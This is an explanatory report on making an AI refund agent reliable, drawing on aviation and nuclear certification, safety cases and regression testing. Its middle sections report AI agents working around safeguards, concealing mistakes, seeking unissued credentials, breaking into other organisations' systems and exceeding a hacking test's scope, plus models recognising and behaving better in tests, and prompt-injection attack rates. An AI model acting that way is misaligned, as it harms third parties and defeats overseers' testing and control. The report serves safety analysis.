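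Fable 5.1 did best as a browser agent with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which check both the text coming in and the actions going out. None of 1,100 attempts succeeded. By the rule of three, the success rate of these attacks is below about 0.3%. However, the attacks were developed against an older model, so their writers had no chance to adapt them to the new safeguards. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both checks independently, but an attacker can write one text with both in mind, so both may fail together. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

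### When the agent works around a limit

An agent may also treat a limit as an obstacle to its task when no attacker is involved. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases in which OpenAI's models concealed mistakes, looked for credentials that nobody had given them, or put files on the public internet. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. In a small share of them, agents seriously evaded monitoring, for example by adding code to a project's main version without permission.

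When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it caught the model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of responses. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. The refund agent makes 40,000 tool calls a day, so a rate of 0.01% per call would mean four such cases a day. The true number could be much lower, because the refund agent has few tools and a narrow job, but it could also be higher, because monitoring may miss some cases.

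This behaviour upsets the earlier calculation for mass cancellations, in which the agent makes a forbidden attempt once in 10,000 requests and the scaffold's limit fails once in 1,000 attempts. Suppose the agent responds to each refusal by trying something different, up to 20 times, and each try has an independent chance of one in 1,000 of getting through. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 0.02,

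so a mass cancellation could happen once in about 500,000 requests, or every eight months. The scaffold can prevent this by ending the agent's work on a request after the first refusal and passing it to a clerk. It should still let the agent retry after an ordinary timeout, so programmers have to give refusals and timeouts different codes.

The most worrying measured rate comes from a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to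 36%. The airline can't use that rate for its own agent, because this behaviour is far more likely in a hacking test without safeguards than in a refund request.

### Weak controls or more capable models?

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the 2026 incidents. The four cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) support this view. In these cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Checking the connection beforehand would have prevented all four incidents.

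OpenAI blames both weak controls and models that improved faster than it expected. "I think it's a combination," Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin. The AISI case fits this explanation better than carelessness alone. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, as it normally did in such tests, and evidently did not expect the model to use it the way it did. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default.

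Hochstein draws a different lesson from OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. He sees the agents' behavior more as pursuing their goal in a way people would not have expected than as making a mistake. An engineer can usually predict what a colleague will do, because someone who behaved as unreasonably as these agents would soon lose their job. Hochstein expects agents to become harder to predict, rather than more human-like, as they become more capable.

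His forecast may be wrong, but it is another reason to give an agent a list of permitted websites instead of a list of blocked ones. The security experts are probably right about many past incidents, but their remedy hinders an agent whose job requires wide access.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University point out that inconsistent behaviour is enough to make an agent a threat, even without an attacker or a wrong goal. But a consistent agent can also pursue the wrong goal every time. If the refund agent issued an unauthorised voucher whenever the payment tool failed, it would be perfectly consistent. The researchers deliberately leave attacks and the alignment of an agent's values out of their reliability measurements, so a high score doesn't rule out either problem.

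### When the model notices the test

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and made the engine run cleaner during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

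Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model recognised a web-search benchmark and obtained the benchmark's answers, which puts the model's score in doubt. Anthropic later found signs that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, sometimes recognised tests without mentioning it. Testers therefore can't rely on what a model writes about its own reasoning.

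Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour much. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a test environment that tempts them to cheat, then added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A test labelled this way would therefore make Fable 5.2's cheating look about five times rarer than an unlabelled test would. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative.

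The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a more direct experiment. A model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning. The effect was clear but incomplete, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

Suppose a model recognises a share a of its test runs. If it fails at the rate f₁ in those runs and f₂ in the rest, then

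measured failure rate = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₂.

If the agent never fails in a test it recognises, f₁ is zero and the rate in unrecognised runs is the measured rate divided by (1 − a). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic analysed Mythos 5.2's internal calculations and found that recognising a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for other recent models. If a were also 43%, the true rate would be 1.75 times the measured one. The airline's 600 clean runs would count as only 342, so it could rule out a failure rate above one in 114 instead of one in 200.

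That correction is manageable, but it could be much larger for rare and severe failures. A scenario that tempts an agent to cancel thousands of bookings probably looks more like a test than an ordinary refund does. If the model recognised 99% of such scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in them, the true failure rate would be 100 times the measured one. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

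The direction matters because a model may behave worse when it thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for believing so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat this behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation. This seems right, since Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones in the original incident.

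The airline can use common failures to check for this problem. If its tests predict ten wrong refunds a day and clerks who audit live decisions find 17, the tests underestimate the failure rate, whether because the model recognised them as tests or for another reason. The check won't work for failures that are too rare to count in live use.

### Planning for an opponent

Nuclear regulators treat sabotage separately from equipment failure. The NRC defines a design basis threat, the attacker that every power plant must be able to defend against, instead of estimating how often someone will attack. The public description includes well-trained, armed groups, vehicle bombs, help from an insider and attacks on computers, but the NRC keeps the details secret. Mock attackers test each plant's guards at least once every three years. Operators don't have to design their plants to withstand an attack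 by an enemy state.

Aviation also has separate security rules. Annex 17 of the Chicago Convention covers deliberate attacks, and the standard DO-326A covers deliberate electronic interference with an aircraft's systems.

Security measures can create new hazards if they assume that insiders are harmless. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines installed cockpit doors that intruders couldn't force open. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock the captain out and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. The refund agent is also an insider, so the airline's safeguards shouldn't depend on its good behaviour.

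The airline could define its design basis threat as a group of 100 customers with valid bookings who know the agent's instructions and can send as many messages as they like. It could then follow the FAA's approach to flying in cloud and set the probability of a successful injection to 1. The airline would then need to know what an agent under an attacker's full control could do, but not how often attacks succeed.

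If the scaffold limits each request to the verified customer's own bookings, the attackers can't reach anyone else's data. If it also limits refunds to the original card and the price paid, each attacker can take back about $200, for a total of $20,000. The worst case is a group that flies first and claims refunds afterwards, which a coded check for used tickets would stop. The airline should then hire people to attack a copy of the whole system, including any older model that handles some of the requests, and let them change their methods after each failure.

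## Certification, safety cases and the decision to deploy

The airline now has test results, limits enforced in code, a measure of how often its clerks catch the agent's errors, and a report from the people it hired to attack the system. Someone has to decide whether this is enough to let the agent deal with real customers. A regulator makes that decision for a new airliner, but people who want AI to meet aviation's standards often misunderstand how the regulator does it.

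### How aviation approves software

No aircraft maker shows that its software fails less than once in a billion hours, because the tests would take over 100,000 years. The one-in-a-billion limit applies instead to catastrophic failure conditions of the aircraft's systems, such as the loss of all pitch control. Engineers can often use the failure rates of pumps, sensors and wiring to estimate how much worn parts contribute to such a condition. Even then, the FAA regards a design that meets the limit as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

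Regulators judge software mainly by how its developers made it. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, which depend on the worst failure the software could contribute to:

| Level | Worst failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself |
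| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount, but tests must cover the requirements |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

A developer who follows the standard should satisfy every objective for the software's level and keep records that show this, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The levels have no assigned failure rates, so an engineer can't use a program's Level A status to justify entering a failure rate of one in a billion in a fault tree.

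Suppose the airline applied Level A to one rule in its scaffold: pay a refund if the ticket is unused and either the airline cancelled the flight or the fare is refundable. The developers would trace the written requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, and trace each test to the requirement. For many of the objectives, someone other than the author would have to do the checking. Four tests would exercise the code fully:

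| Test | Ticket unused | Flight cancelled | Fare refundable | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the cancellation, tests 2 and 3 only in the fare, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the customer has used the ticket. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy Level B. If the check for used tickets never worked, both tests would still pass, but test 4 would reveal the fault.

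Engineers call this structural coverage. Its purpose, according to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), is to show that the tests are adequate or to help engineers improve them. Code that no test reaches may also do something that no requirement calls for. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that the coverage and tracing records together show that every function of the program comes from a requirement.

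Aircraft software made this way has a very good record, though it is hard to say how much each objective contributes to it.

### Why a language model can't meet the objectives

The airline could write its refund limits to this standard, but the model couldn't meet it because the model has no complete written specification to trace. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE for an FAA meeting, describes the same gap for all machine learning. People design ordinary software for other people to read, whereas training produces a design that people can't directly understand or trace to a function.

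Structural coverage fails for the opposite reason, because it is too easy to achieve. The program that runs a language model is a fairly short loop that multiplies and adds numbers, and one customer's message may execute nearly all of it. A tester could type "hello" and report almost full coverage without learning anything about how the model handles refunds, because what the model has learned is in the numbers rather than in the branches of the code. For the same reason, nobody can list everything the model can do beyond its requirements. An independent checker could read the training code but would have no detailed specification to compare the trained model with.

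The FAA describes DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, "but not the only means". A company could propose another way to show that a language model is safe enough for an aircraft, but it would be hard to find one that a regulator would accept.

### What regulators allow so far

SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a certification standard for machine learning in aviation. Their draft sets requirements for a model's measured performance, training data and training process, in place of tracing requirements to code. The first issue covers only models that learn from examples with known answers (supervised learning) and stop learning before use. It also stops at Level C, so it excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

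The slides don't mention language models, but the limits would exclude most of those that run agents. A rented model usually meets the condition that its parameters stay fixed in use. However, developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and the committee has left that technique for a second issue. The first issue also doesn't cover attacks, which is a serious gap for any system that reads text from strangers.

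The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI requirements in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA plans to add generative AI later. EASA expects the requirements to maintain aviation's current level of safety. They are not yet law, and Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not answered the comments as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

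EASA intends to address language models. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives them as an example of "hybrid AI", which combines learning with other techniques. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a concept paper that adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations where the human user may be absent.

Language models may reach aviation sooner as tools on the ground. At an EASA event, the Lufthansa Group described its work on a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A mechanic would meet that condition by tracing the fault with the manual and a meter, but not by reading the assistant's diagnosis and finding it plausible. EASA also warns that just putting a person "in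 the loop" is not enough, which fits the finding that people who approve an agent's commands often miss bad ones.

Similarly, the FAA's 2024 roadmap separates models that stop learning before use from those that keep learning during use. The FAA favours starting with low-risk uses.

The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in 2024, which did not create a separate approval process for language models. They advised developers to consider how much the AI does alone and what would happen if it failed. A system that searches plant documents poses little risk by either measure, because an engineer can check its answers against the original document. The owner of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, announced that year that it would use generative AI for this purpose.

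None of these rules covers the refund agent, since a wrong refund doesn't endanger a flight. The airline has to make its own case for deploying it.

### A safety case for the refund agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have relied on safety cases for decades, and required them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its system is safe, and the regulator looks for weaknesses in the explanation rather than giving the operator a complete list of things to do.

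The airline's case has to begin with its scope. EASA suggests that authorities ask what an AI system should not be used for, and the airline could answer that its agent must not handle mass cancellations or pay new accounts without a clerk. The case applies to one version of the model, one prompt, one set of tools and up to 2,000 requests a day. It then makes a claim for each of the airline's three targets:

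| Claim | Evidence | Main assumptions | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one wrong refund decision in 200 requests | 600 replayed requests without a mistake | The replayed requests resemble live ones, and the model behaves the same in tests | Ten or more mistakes in 1,000 live decisions that clerks audit |
| At most one data leak in 100,000 requests | 300 replayed requests in which the agent never asks for a stranger's record, and 3,000 planted attempts that the access rule blocks | The scaffold has identified the customer correctly, and there is no other route to the data | One record or email that gets past the access rule |
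| At most one mass cancellation in 10 million requests | Replayed requests and planted attempts, as in the earlier containment calculation | The agent and the limit fail independently, and the limit is switched on | A release that changes both, or a check that finds the limit off |

The claim about wrong refunds depends almost entirely on testing. An agent that only just met the target would make five mistakes in 1,000 decisions on average, and ten or more about 3% of the time. So if the clerks find ten mistakes, the airline should assume the original test was misleading and send refund requests to clerks until it knows why.

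The safety case for data leaks relies heavily on the access rule. By the rule of three, the replayed requests show that the agent asks for a stranger's record at most once in 100 requests, and the planted attempts show that the rule fails at most once in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, a leak happens at most once in 100,000 requests, and the airline avoids the 300,000 test requests it would need to show this directly. The scaffold also has to restrict emails to the address on the booking, or the agent could leak a record that it was entitled to open.

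An attacker can make the agent ask for strangers' records as often as he likes, so the 300 replayed requests provide no evidence that the system is safe against attack. The part of the safety case that covers attackers depends on the access rule alone, and a programmer's line-by-line inspection of that rule is better evidence than a count of blocked attempts.

The target allows about seven leaks a year, so one leak doesn't show that the rate is too high. But a leak through a route the airline believed it had closed shows that the argument is wrong, and the airline should withdraw the claim without waiting for more leaks.

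The cancellation limit could also break without anyone noticing, because nobody depends on it on a normal day. Aircraft have the same problem with backup parts. One method the FAA accepts for significant hidden failures is to multiply the failure rate by the time a failure could stay hidden, and keep the result to no more than one in 1,000. If the airline expects its limit to break once a year (an invented figure), a daily test gives one in 365, which is too high, but a test every eight hours gives one in 1,095, which is acceptable. A computer can easily run that test by planting a forbidden cancellation.

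### Safety cases for frontier models

Since 2024, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere have sketched safety cases for the most capable AI models. Some rely on inability, meaning that the model isn't capable enough to cause a particular harm, for example because it fails every test of a skill that a serious cyberattack requires. Others rely on control, meaning that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it.

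Arguments from inability were easier to make when models were weaker, and a developer has to withdraw one as soon as a new model, or a better way of prompting the old one, passes the test. Arguments from control last longer but depend on the safeguards working against a model that may try to bypass them. The airline's claim about mass cancellations is a small argument from control, and it is much easier to make than one for a general-purpose agent because the airline can state the forbidden action in one line of code.

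### When the argument becomes a sales document

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for it. The Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, which was fuel reaching a hot pipe. BAE Systems had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified", and had not made this clear to its customer. Haddon-Cave thought the root cause was that those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork.

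A serious objection to safety cases in general is that an author who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and a long document with many diagrams can hide a weak step. An airline that has already announced its AI refund agent would also have an incentive to look for evidence that the agent is safe.

Independent review is the usual remedy, but it can fail too. The Nimrod's independent reviewer, the defence company QinetiQ, approved the work without having read BAE Systems' reports. A reviewer needs time to read the evidence, the right to run new tests and the authority to refuse approval. The airline could ask its reviewer to produce at least one wrong refund or blocked leak that the developers had not seen, because a reviewer who hasn't tried to break the system has mostly relied on its description.

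Some safety engineers also want authors to record their doubts beside each claim, with the reason for accepting or rejecting each doubt. One doubt about the refund agent would be that the model might recognise replayed requests as tests. The airline's answer is the clerks' audit of live decisions, which works for wrong refunds but not for mass cancellations. Writing this down makes the gap hard to overlook. The record won't help if authors leave out doubts they would rather not discuss, so the reviewer should be able to add others.

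Authors can also state how confident they are in their claims. The airline's three claims depend on five statistical bounds, one for wrong refunds and two for each of the others. If each bound has 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all five hold is only about 75%. To reach 95% overall, the airline needs 99% for each, which takes about one and a half times as many tests. These figures leave out the chance that an assumption is false, which is harder to estimate and probably matters more, so an honest author would report the 95% and say that this chance has not been quantified.

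Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases". They would be short, easy to understand and written by the people who operate the system. The airline could start with the table above and a page on each row.

### When the maker does much of the checking

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a faulty reading from a single sensor led a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong, and careful tracing from requirements to code can't correct that.

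Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. Investigators for the US House of Representatives found that Boeing did not share this result with the FAA. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted for the FAA while on Boeing's payroll, at a time when Boeing was hurrying to compete with Airbus.

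Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any regulator could, and the FAA doesn't have enough staff to repeat their work. But an outsider should have tested the assumption about pilots' reactions. Congress changed the certification law in 2020, so the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and the time pilots take to respond to them. The FAA also expects manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can act on it in time.

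AI developers still do most of the safety testing of their own models and write the reports on it. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. How much these audits reveal will depend on what the auditors can see. An auditor who only checked that a company followed its own written procedures might well have passed MCAS, while one with access to the raw results could have found the ten-second test. An annual audit may also come after several models have been released and replaced.

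The Illinois audits won't cover the airline, which is a customer of such a developer. The airline can still ask someone outside the agent's project to approve the safety case, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date.

### Should AI copy nuclear regulation?

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the company's framework for handling severe risks. He wrote in The Atlantic, as recounted in Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, that leading AI companies should operate like the aviation or nuclear industry, with redundant safeguards and careful planning, so that inevitable human errors don't lead to disaster. He blamed recent incidents with AI agents partly on how quickly and flexibly people at these companies work.

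In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj worries that if one company releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take it as permission to do the same. Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential but wants AI companies to act before it arrives, as the nuclear industry did. After Three Mile Island, American reactor operators founded an institute that sends experienced staff to inspect one another's plants. They had a strong reason to cooperate, because an accident at the worst plant could have closed every plant.

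Critics of nuclear-style licensing note that the NRC approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. They argue that strict and changing rules made nuclear plants too expensive, so the United States burned more coal, and the air pollution killed far more people than nuclear power would have. They expect AI licences to delay useful products in the same way and to protect the few companies that can afford the paperwork.

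Licensing explains only part of that history. Electricity demand grew more slowly in the 1970s, interest rates rose, and many projects were badly managed. The NRC took about four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the builders then took more than 11 years to bring the first into service. Critics can reply that safety rules also slow construction after the licence. They have at least partly persuaded the US government, which issued an executive order in 2025 directing the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

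The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A company could adopt Robinson's safeguards and Bhardwaj's self-regulation tomorrow without a licence, but keeping an expensive safeguard after a competitor drops it is harder. Bhardwaj's description of the industry suggests that many companies wouldn't do so without pressure from a government, an insurer or their customers. Japan Today reports that, after a meeting at the White House, leading AI executives promised internal controls and outside analysts as an alternative to government rules. Such promises will be much easier to believe if the outside analysts can publish what they find.

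Requiring a licence for every agent would be excessive. The refund agent's worst failure would cost an estimated $10 million, and the airline can limit the loss with a few lines of code. Under EASA's principle that the effort should match the risk, the strictest checks would apply to the few systems that could cause a disaster, whether or not a government licensed them.

### Certification is slower than the models

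Regulators also have trouble keeping up. After the first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish their machine-learning standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* later listed it as still a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026, more than seven years after the committee began. A company that changes models every six months would use about 14 in that time. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

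Some of the delay is useful, because the 1,800 comments contain a good deal of experience and a rushed standard could lead regulators to approve unsafe systems for decades. But a regulator that certifies one version of a model may finish after the developer has withdrawn it. When a company modifies approved aircraft software, the FAA expects it to analyse what the change affects and repeat the necessary checks. That works well if a programmer has altered 50 lines, but a new language model may differ from the old one in every parameter, so it isn't clear that any of the old test results still apply.

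The airline can reduce this problem by relying on the model as little as possible. When it changes models, its tests of the access rule and the cancellation limit remain valid as long as that code stays the same. It has to replay the requests that test for data leaks and mass cancellations, but can do so fairly quickly in a copy of the booking system. No similar code protects against wrong refunds, so the airline must establish that claim again for every new model.

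## Testing and releasing changes to models, prompts and tools

Rewording the agent's prompt, adding a tool or rewriting a tool's description can break something that used to work and invalidate the airline's evidence, just as changing the model can. Someone will make changes like these, perhaps several times a month.

Programmers look for such breakage with regression tests, which they repeat after every change. Suppose a programmer rewrites the airline's date converter to accept two-digit years. She then runs 500 tests, each with an input and a known right answer, which takes a few seconds. If the test for "03/04" passed yesterday and fails today, her new code is almost certainly to blame, because the converter always gives the same output for the same input, it affects only the code that uses it, and nobody else has changed it since yesterday. All three conditions can be false for an agent.

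### Different answers at temperature zero

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each fragment of text. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable fragment, so the same input should produce the same text. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article, the AI company Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 fragments. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

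The differences start with rounding. A computer that kept only three digits would work out 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000 if it added from the left, because it would round 1,004 down each time. If it added the fours first, it would get 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result slightly, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable fragments the model picks.

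Thinking Machines found that the order varies mainly with the number of requests in a batch. A server handles several customers' requests together, and its software adds up the numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are. The refund agent's decision can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. Many engineers instead blame the chips, which run thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in any sequence, but Thinking Machines got an identical result every time it ran the same multiplication on the same chip.

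The researchers rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds instead of 26. An airline that rents its model can't install the fix itself. The fix also wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a new prompt changes the calculation from the start, so even a perfectly repeatable agent can go from right to wrong on a borderline request.

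Hardware can also distort a comparison. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9% with the number and type of chips and the batch size, even with deliberate randomness turned off. The airline should therefore run the old and new versions during the same hours and on the same service, rather than compare today's results with last month's.

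### Changes that spread, and changes nobody announced

In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the prompt of its programming agent, Claude Code, to make its answers shorter. The line limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that this line, together with other prompt changes, made the agent write worse code. A model reads its whole prompt at every step, so nobody can look up which steps a sentence affects, the way a programmer can look up which parts of a program use the date converter. The airline therefore has to rerun its full set of tests even if it has changed only the greeting.

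The supplier may also change the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name. A company that builds its own agent can often use a dated version of the model that stays the same until the supplier retires it.

Even then, the servers can change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug in August 2025 that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, where the answers were worse. The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine adjustment to how traffic was shared among the servers then raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A customer who had kept the same model and changed nothing else could still have received worse answers. The airline should therefore run its tests on a schedule as well as after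 its own changes.

### Building a test suite

A reasonable procedure for the refund agent looks like this:

1. Record the exact version of the model, prompt, tool descriptions and scaffold, and settings such as how long the model may think. Change one of them at a time where possible.
2. Keep a suite of past failures and critical tasks.
3. Run every case several times on each version, starting each run from a fresh copy of the booking system.
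4. Grade the final state of the bookings and payments with code where possible.
5. Compare the two versions case by case.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects, but a mature agent needs more tasks. The airline can take its tasks from complaints, mistakes clerks have caught and incident reviews. A regression suite should have a pass rate near 100%. Harder tasks can move into it once the agent has mastered them.

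The test suite needs requests the agent should refuse as well as ones it should grant. Anthropic learned this from web search, where testing only questions that needed a search could have produced a model that searched for almost everything. Similarly, a refund suite containing only cases where customers were wrongly refused would push the airline's developers towards an agent that pays everyone.

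A fresh copy of the booking system matters because data left over from one run can affect the next. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts. For the refund agent, a payment left over from the previous run could make a failed refund look like a success.

In Anthropic's example of a refund task, code checks that the refund has gone through, that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the amount is at most $100. A second model grades what code can't, such as whether the agent explained the outcome clearly. Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that nobody expected. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* puts more emphasis on the steps an agent takes. In one of its example tests, an agent fails if it answers a question about today's weather without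 searching. Tests for the refund agent need to check both the result and some of the steps, because the agent has to verify the customer's identity before making the payment.

Sometimes a grader and the agent's owner would disagree about whether the agent succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. Anthropic presents this as a limit of the test, but an airline would probably count it as a failure and close the loophole.

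### Comparing two versions case by case

Suppose the airline runs 1,000 cases on the old and new versions, with these invented results:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version succeeds** | 920 | 30 |
| **Old version fails** | 30 | 20 |

Both versions score 95%, but 30 requests that used to work now fail, and 30 that used to fail now work. If most of the new failures are group bookings, the airline has a serious regression that the overall score doesn't show.

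Some of the 30 may be bad luck. If the airline compared the erratic agent from earlier, which fails on any request 10% of the time, with an identical copy of itself, about 90 of the 1,000 cases would look newly broken and another 90 newly fixed. Running each case five times on each version removes most of these false alarms. By chance, only about five cases would succeed all five times on the old version and two or fewer times on the new one, and a clerk can read those records in an afternoon.

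### How many runs it takes

To detect a fall in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, the airline needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs of each version. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none (5% significance), and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power).

| Fall in success rate | Runs per version |
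|---|---|
| 95% to 83% | 100 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 |
| 95% to 93% | 2,200 |
| 95% to 94.5% | 31,000 |
| 99.5% to 99% | 4,700 |

A test of 100 runs, which many teams would consider decent, reliably reveals only changes that more than triple the failures. The relevant row for the airline's first target is the last one, which shows a version that makes twice as many wrong decisions as the target allows.

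Small falls can also add up. Four changes that each lower the success rate by half a percentage point would take it from 95% to 93%, and a test with 2,200 runs per version would probably miss all four. The airline should therefore compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with the version it replaces.

Pairing the cases, so that both versions attempt the same requests, can save a lot of this work. Only the cases where the results differ carry information about which version is better. If a share b of cases newly fail and a share c newly succeed, the airline needs about

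n = 7.85 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

cases. With 3% newly failing and 1% newly succeeding, the success rate falls by two points and the airline needs 785 cases instead of 2,200.

The saving depends on the agent failing on the same requests each time. If an erratic agent went from 95% to 93% on every request, its failures before and after the change would be independent. About 6.65% of cases would newly fail and 4.65% would newly succeed, so the airline would again need about 2,200 cases. But repeating a case with this agent is as good as finding a new one, so 220 cases run ten times each would be enough. A predictable agent would give the same result all ten times, so the airline would have to find more cases.

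### Google's nightly tests

Google tests its reliability agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether to allow a new release. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how a language model grades the agent's investigation and code grades its final remedy. The agent gets credit for the remedy only if it names the exact action, including the program and version to restore, so a general suggestion to "roll back" counts as wrong.

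Establishing the right answers to test against takes the most work. Google sorts its answers into bronze (generated by simple rules), silver (generated by software to a higher standard) and gold (verified by experts). Experts can't check every incident, so they check a varied sample, which Google uses to correct the scores based on bronze and silver answers.

With invented numbers, the correction could work like this. The refund agent agrees with the cheap labels on 90% of cases. Experts check a sample and find that when the two agree, both are wrong 2% of the time, and when they disagree, the agent is right 40% of the time. Its true success rate is then

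0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.922,

which is slightly better than it looked. The correction is only as good as the sample, and for rare types of request the sample may contain hardly any cases.

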